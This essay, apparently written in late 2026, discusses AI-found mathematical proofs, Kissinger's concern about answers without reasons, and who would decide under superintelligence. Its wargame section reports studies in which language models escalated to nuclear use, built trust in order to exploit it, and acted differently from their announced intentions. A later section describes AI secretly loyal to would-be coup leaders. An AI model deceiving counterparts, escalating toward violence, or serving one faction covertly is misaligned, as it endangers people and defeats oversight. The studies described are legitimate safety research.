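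Bessent's objection is harder for Amodei to answer. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. An American law can't bind the developers of those models. If Beijing adopted a similar waiting period, Washington would have to know whether a Chinese lab was using its newest model for research, and counting chips wouldn't reveal that. Evaluators from each country would probably have to work inside the other's labs, which neither government has proposed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they still have tariffs to settle.

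## What superintelligence would do to human knowledge and social order

Kissinger predicted that machines would give people correct answers without reasons, and that societies would then struggle to explain the world to themselves. This was his oldest worry, and Washington and Beijing could keep every promise they make about AI without addressing it. In 2018 his main evidence was a program that played chess. By late 2026 the evidence was much stronger, because AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, and mathematicians were trying to work out why the proofs succeed.

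### Knowing, checking and understanding

Someone can know that a result is true without being able to check it, and can check it without understanding why it holds. For example, a child who remembers from school Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes knows it is true. Someone who follows the proof has checked it. If you multiply all the primes on any finite list and add one, no prime on the list divides the result evenly, so at least one prime must be missing from the list. Someone who can adapt this proof to show that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 understands why the theorem holds.

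De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs are special because they give people a reason to believe something without relying on anyone's word. In principle, any reader can check a proof. For most of history, people had to follow a proof to check it, so checking it also meant understanding it.

Software has now separated them. In Lean, the most popular proof assistant, an author writes every step of a proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each one. A mathematician who trusts the kernel needs to read only the statement of the theorem and the definitions it uses.

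### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture VP ≠ VNP. Its model Claude had found and written the proof. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls the theorem the field's most important result of the year so far.

The theorem concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. In a larger grid, both add up many such products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. These signs make it possible to compute the determinant much faster. For a grid with 100 rows, the usual method takes about 330,000 multiplications, while the best known methods for the permanent need roughly 2¹⁰⁰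 steps, a number with 31 digits. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no method using only additions and multiplications could compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the number of rows *n*, such as *n*³ or *n*¹⁰.

Claude proved that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as

n^(c × (log n)^(1/3))

where *c* is a fixed positive number. The exponent keeps rising as *n* does, so it eventually passes 3, 10 or any other fixed power. It rises very slowly, though, and a large gap remains between this minimum and the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known methods.

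Everyone can now know that Valiant was right to conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs come with Lean versions, which certify them to a higher standard than a journal would normally require. Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and its Lean code has about 73,000 lines, according to Faisal (2026) in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*.

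People have made a good start on understanding the proofs. Within a day, Aaronson could outline both. Each has a difficult "compression" step followed by diagonalization, the method Georg Cantor used in 1891 to show that no list can contain every real number. Cantor built a number that differs from the first on the list in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. Aaronson could also explain how diagonalization gets around one of the known obstacles to such proofs, but not yet how the arguments avoid another.

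*两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that no mathematician had yet worked through all of Anthropic's proof. Tom Gur of Cambridge said that it went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had, and that they still had to learn how widely its tools apply. But the paper is 70 pages long and an expert can name its main steps after one evening, so it is a poor example of knowledge beyond human reach.

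### The Riemann proof and how fast people catch up

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spread, fits Kissinger's prediction better. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper.

Alpöge chose the direction by seeing how two ideas might combine in a simpler setting, but he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He presented a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The next day, the organizations behind Lean and its main library declared "full confidence" in the proof (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). But the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026,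 *After the heroes*).

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the proof the day after the announcement. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), he explains why the Lean statements mean what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. He then had the computer recheck every file, list the assumptions, and repeat the check with a second, independently written kernel. These steps guard against the main ways a Lean proof can mislead, which are a bug in the kernel and a theorem that doesn't mean what readers think it means.

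Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, together with Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. At 30 seconds a line, a reader would need 68 working years to read the original proof and about four months to read the new one.

Even the shorter code doesn't explain the proof. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the proof in the style of ordinary number theory, with help from three AI systems. By November 22 it was 265 pages long, but its central inequality rested on 13 statements that the guide didn't prove. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves (*The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Hundreds of them, keen to begin, crowded into a lecture on the proof at Cambridge on December 1 (*Jack Thorne on the proof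 of the Riemann hypothesis*, Plus Maths, 2026).

Two other results differ in how easily people can understand them. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to solve a textbook problem, finding the cheapest network that connects a set of points. They wrote that AI had generated the main ideas and that they had checked, simplified and clarified the work. People can read that paper and learn from it. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately, is much harder to read. Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for much of her career. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that, after a first reading, she called one of its constructions "some alien craziness" and said nobody could read the paper without AI help.

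Kissinger was right about the order of events, since the answer now often comes before the reason. Nothing so far shows that people will never understand the reasons, and the greater difficulty is how fast new results arrive. OpenAI released the Unique Games proof on October 6 along with 371 other results, almost none of which anyone had yet understood. If three specialists needed six months to understand each result, the whole release would take 558 person-years of expert work.

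### What the Fields medalists want to protect

On September 11, before most of these results appeared, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,000 people signed it within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The medalists accept that AI can solve major open problems. They object to companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solutions were only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026) summarizes their fear that a mass of true-or-false verdicts could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

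Terence Tao, one of the 25, had explained the reasoning a month earlier in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), which breaks problem solving into five stages. Someone finds a proof, verifies it and explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it and accept it, and eventually it enters the textbooks in its best form. When people did all of this, progress at one stage usually brought progress at the next, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of overall progress. AI greatly speeds up the first two stages. Tao expects proofs to pile up in front of each later stage, in a field whose journals, prizes and jobs are all organized on the assumption that proofs are scarce.

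Tao thinks better writing by AI would solve only part of this. Readers can tell where the real difficulty lies from a human author's apologies and unusually careful passages, which a perfectly smooth text lacks. He learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by struggling through Bourgain's papers.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that standards of understanding have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, a twentieth-century theorem, takes up thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He expects groups of mathematicians to interpret machine proofs in the same way. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks one person must grasp the whole argument, but it assumes there will be enough trained people to form such groups.

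The medalists' declaration gives a reason for doubt. According to 第一财经, it counts students among the profession's most precious resources and says that teachers set problems partly to develop the abilities students need for research. A student who takes the answers from a machine may never develop those abilities.

If fewer people train as mathematicians, the field will lose readers just as the number of proofs to read rises sharply. People could still learn to follow the proofs, but too few would have spent the ten years it takes. This is a more likely route to the outcome Kissinger feared than the one he imagined, in which no human mind could follow the explanations.

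AI can also help people read proofs. Moshkovitz had a model collect claims scattered through the Unique Games paper into a statement she could use, and AI helped write Rubinstein's guide. If models become as good at teaching proofs as they are at finding them, the backlog could shrink, though people would still have to want to learn the proofs.

### Where answers are harder to check

In most fields, researchers can't check an answer by running a program overnight. If AI suggests new drugs faster than laboratories can test them, untested suggestions will pile up, much as Tao expects proofs to, and biologists would be worse off than mathematicians because their tests take longer.

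Having too many hypotheses is a harder problem for biologists than having too many machine-checked proofs is for mathematicians, because biologists don't know which hypotheses are true.

| What the machine offers | How people could check it | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| A proof written in Lean | Run the kernel | Hours or days |
| A new drug | Test it in cells, animals and then patients | Often ten years or more |
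| Advice to escalate a war | Follow it, without ever seeing what the alternative would have brought | Possibly forever |

Missing explanations do the most harm in the lower rows. A person who can check an answer can manage for a while without an explanation, but a president who can't check the advice has almost nothing else to judge it by.

### Judgment in war

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie nevertheless saw promise in machine advice on war. In a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Vandenbroeck reposted in *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they called AI "immune to fear and favor" and said it brought "a new possibility of objectivity in strategic decision-making". Leaders have often blundered into wars out of fear, pride or obligation to an ally. A machine has no career to protect and can weigh options for days without getting tired.

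The essay contains much of the case against this hope. Wars have usually ended when one side could bear no more, so the essay asks what would restrain a machine that feels no pain. It observes that a chess program might play on to the last pawn if nobody had told it when the game ends. It favors keeping human subjectivity in any decision to use force.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how language models behave as national leaders by having one model play all eight countries in an invented world. On each of 14 turns, every country chose from 27 actions that ran from peace talks to a nuclear attack. Some games started calmly, some with an invasion and some with a cyberattack.

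All five models in the experiment, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes even when the scenario started calmly. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to be helpful and harmless, which justified a nuclear strike by saying "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long out of date by 2026, so the experiment can't show what current ones would do.

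In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more demanding test with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in a crisis. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and then announced an intention and chose an action. The action didn't have to match the announced intention. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

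The models reasoned well about each other. They built up trust in order to exploit it, and they considered how their own moves would look. But at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or gave the other side what it wanted, even though the rules offered several ways to do so. Threats more often led the rival to escalate than to back down. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but turned aggressive when there was a deadline. A government that had tested it as an adviser only without deadlines would have badly misjudged how aggressive it could be.

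The 95% figure comes from only 21 games between three models that are well behind the best ones available now, so it is not an estimate of how often an AI adviser would start a nuclear war. The models had only the information in the simulation and did not have to answer to allies, generals or voters. Giving players a ladder of escalating options may encourage them to escalate, and human players sometimes use nuclear weapons freely in games too. Payne's experiment had no human players for comparison. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared older models with 214 national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed a good deal on particular actions.

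The experiments do give reason to doubt that a machine immune to fear would therefore be objective. A leader who dreads nuclear war has grasped something true about it. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy chose a blockade partly because he feared where an air strike might lead. Payne's models lacked this dread and mostly treated a tactical nuclear weapon as one more option. Having no personal interests doesn't make a machine impartial either, because its developers decide what it learns to value.

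A government could get some of the benefit by asking a model for forecasts that officials can check, such as whether a rival will recall its ambassador within a week. Officials could score hundreds of these forecasts before trusting the model's advice in a crisis. That would test its knowledge of the rival, but not its judgment about what is worth a war. The promise in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions doesn't solve this problem either, because a general who can't evaluate a recommendation may approve it anyway.

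### Three accounts of who would decide

People might pass decisions to machines in other areas besides war. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI rebels and nobody plans it.

One argument is that economies and states serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. This gives ordinary people influence even between elections, since they can strike, emigrate or refuse an order. AI that did these jobs better and more cheaply would remove that need. Each employer would have a good reason to switch, and any that didn't would lose to its competitors. The changes would also reinforce one another, as companies that no longer depended on workers used their wealth to shape laws and public opinion.

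Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what workers buy. A general strike would soon empty its treasury. If AI does most of the work and ten companies pay 80% of the taxes, the same strike costs the government at most 20% of its revenue, while a threat from the ten companies could bring the government down. Political scientists have long noticed a similar pattern in states that depend on oil revenue, where rulers can often ignore their citizens.

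Votes can protect people whom the economy doesn't need, at least where institutions were already strong. Norway is a counterexample to the oil comparison, since it had been a democracy for decades when it struck oil in 1969 and it stayed one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in rich countries are afraid to offend them. But Norway still needed its workers, and pensioners have working children and neighbors. Nobody knows how well votes would protect people if hardly anyone's labor mattered.

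A second prediction is that power will end up with a few people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe leaders who replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal, perhaps secretly, to them alone. Exclusive access to the best models would give these leaders better plans and cyberweapons than anyone trying to stop them would have. Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie raise the possibility that AI companies could form alliances and take over functions of the state. They point out that governments promote these companies abroad while promising to protect citizens from them at home, and doubt that this can last.

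The hopeful accounts begin from the same productivity. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei imagined AI fitting 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five or ten. Sam Altman, in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), wants superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Both essays describe a good result more than they explain how to reach it. To reach it, people would have to share the gains deliberately and keep the ability to change course.

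| Account | Who would end up deciding | What would bring it about | An early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Nobody in particular | Competition between companies and between states | Agencies that could no longer run without AI |
| Concentration of power | A few executives or officials | Exclusive control of obedient AI | Powerful models that no outsider may test |
| Abundance with human direction | Voters and their representatives | Wide access and deliberate sharing | Governments that reverse unpopular uses of AI and make it stick |

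The remedies can conflict. Spreading powerful AI widely makes a coup harder, but it also creates more competitors, each under pressure to replace people with AI. Putting AI under one authority could ease that pressure, but whoever ran the authority would be well placed to seize power.

The economic figures so far don't favor any of the three, since AI has changed national economies very little. Mathematics gives a small early example of people losing influence. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians, drew on more than 600 replies from the profession to recommend how labs should publish their results. It also asked the labs to stop testing advanced problems on private models. A week later OpenAI followed the group's advice to publish and released the 372 results, which it had produced through the kind of testing the group wanted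 stopped. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release "a demonstration of power". Mathematicians could no longer slow such work by declining to do it. They could only complain, although OpenAI still wanted their advice on how to publish.

### Handing over decisions one task at a time

People could end up governed by machines even though few would vote for it, because many acts of government are also routine tasks, such as setting bail, choosing which tax returns to audit and deciding who gets a hospital bed. A country that delegated each of these tasks separately, for sensible reasons, could end up with machines doing most of its governing without parliament ever having voted for it. Kulveit and colleagues describe a very similar process.

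Before delegating a task, a government could ask whether people would be able to take it back. A passenger in a self-driving car can grab the wheel, but a tax agency that let its inspectors go ten years ago can't resume their work next month, even if the law requires human control. Pride may also make people reluctant to take a task back. In the essay that Vandenbroeck reposted, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie warn that people may find it difficult to admit they have ceded too much power to machines.

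### What diplomats could reach

Diplomacy is most useful where a country would like to hold back but fears that a rival won't. Military command is the clearest case. If one side's officers take ten minutes to approve a strike and the other side's machines take ten seconds, the slower side will feel pressure to remove its officers from the decision, even if both governments would rather keep them. An agreement could relieve that pressure if each side could check whether the other was complying, which is very hard with software.

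Some of the pressure behind gradual disempowerment also comes from international competition. A government that taxed automation or kept people in important jobs might worry that foreign competitors would gain. Countries have partly solved similar problems by agreeing on minimum tax rates and labor standards. But much of the pressure comes from rivalry between companies in the same country, which a national legislature can address without other countries' agreement.

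Diplomats can do little about the loss of understanding. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for explaining, refereeing and teaching. Universities decide this through hiring, and journals through what they publish. Schools would have to keep setting problems that AI can solve, because students learn from solving them. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, finds AI a "fantastic tool" at this stage of his career, but he had already learned mathematics without it.

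Courts can require reasons when a machine affects someone's rights. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen a risk score from a program that its maker kept secret. The court allowed judges to use such scores, but only with written warnings about their limits, and not as the deciding factor in a sentence. This modest rule keeps a person responsible for giving the reasons for a sentence.

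Protection against a seizure of power also starts with domestic safeguards. Legislatures can require that outsiders test the models the government uses and that no single official controls them. They can make agencies keep enough trained staff to run a service without AI, and voters can punish a government that doesn't. These safeguards work best in a country that has its own labs. A court in Kenya or Portugal can order a local agency to explain its decision, but it can't easily order a company in California to open the model behind that decision for inspection. Most countries' domestic safeguards will therefore depend partly on what their diplomats can get from the few states where the labs are.
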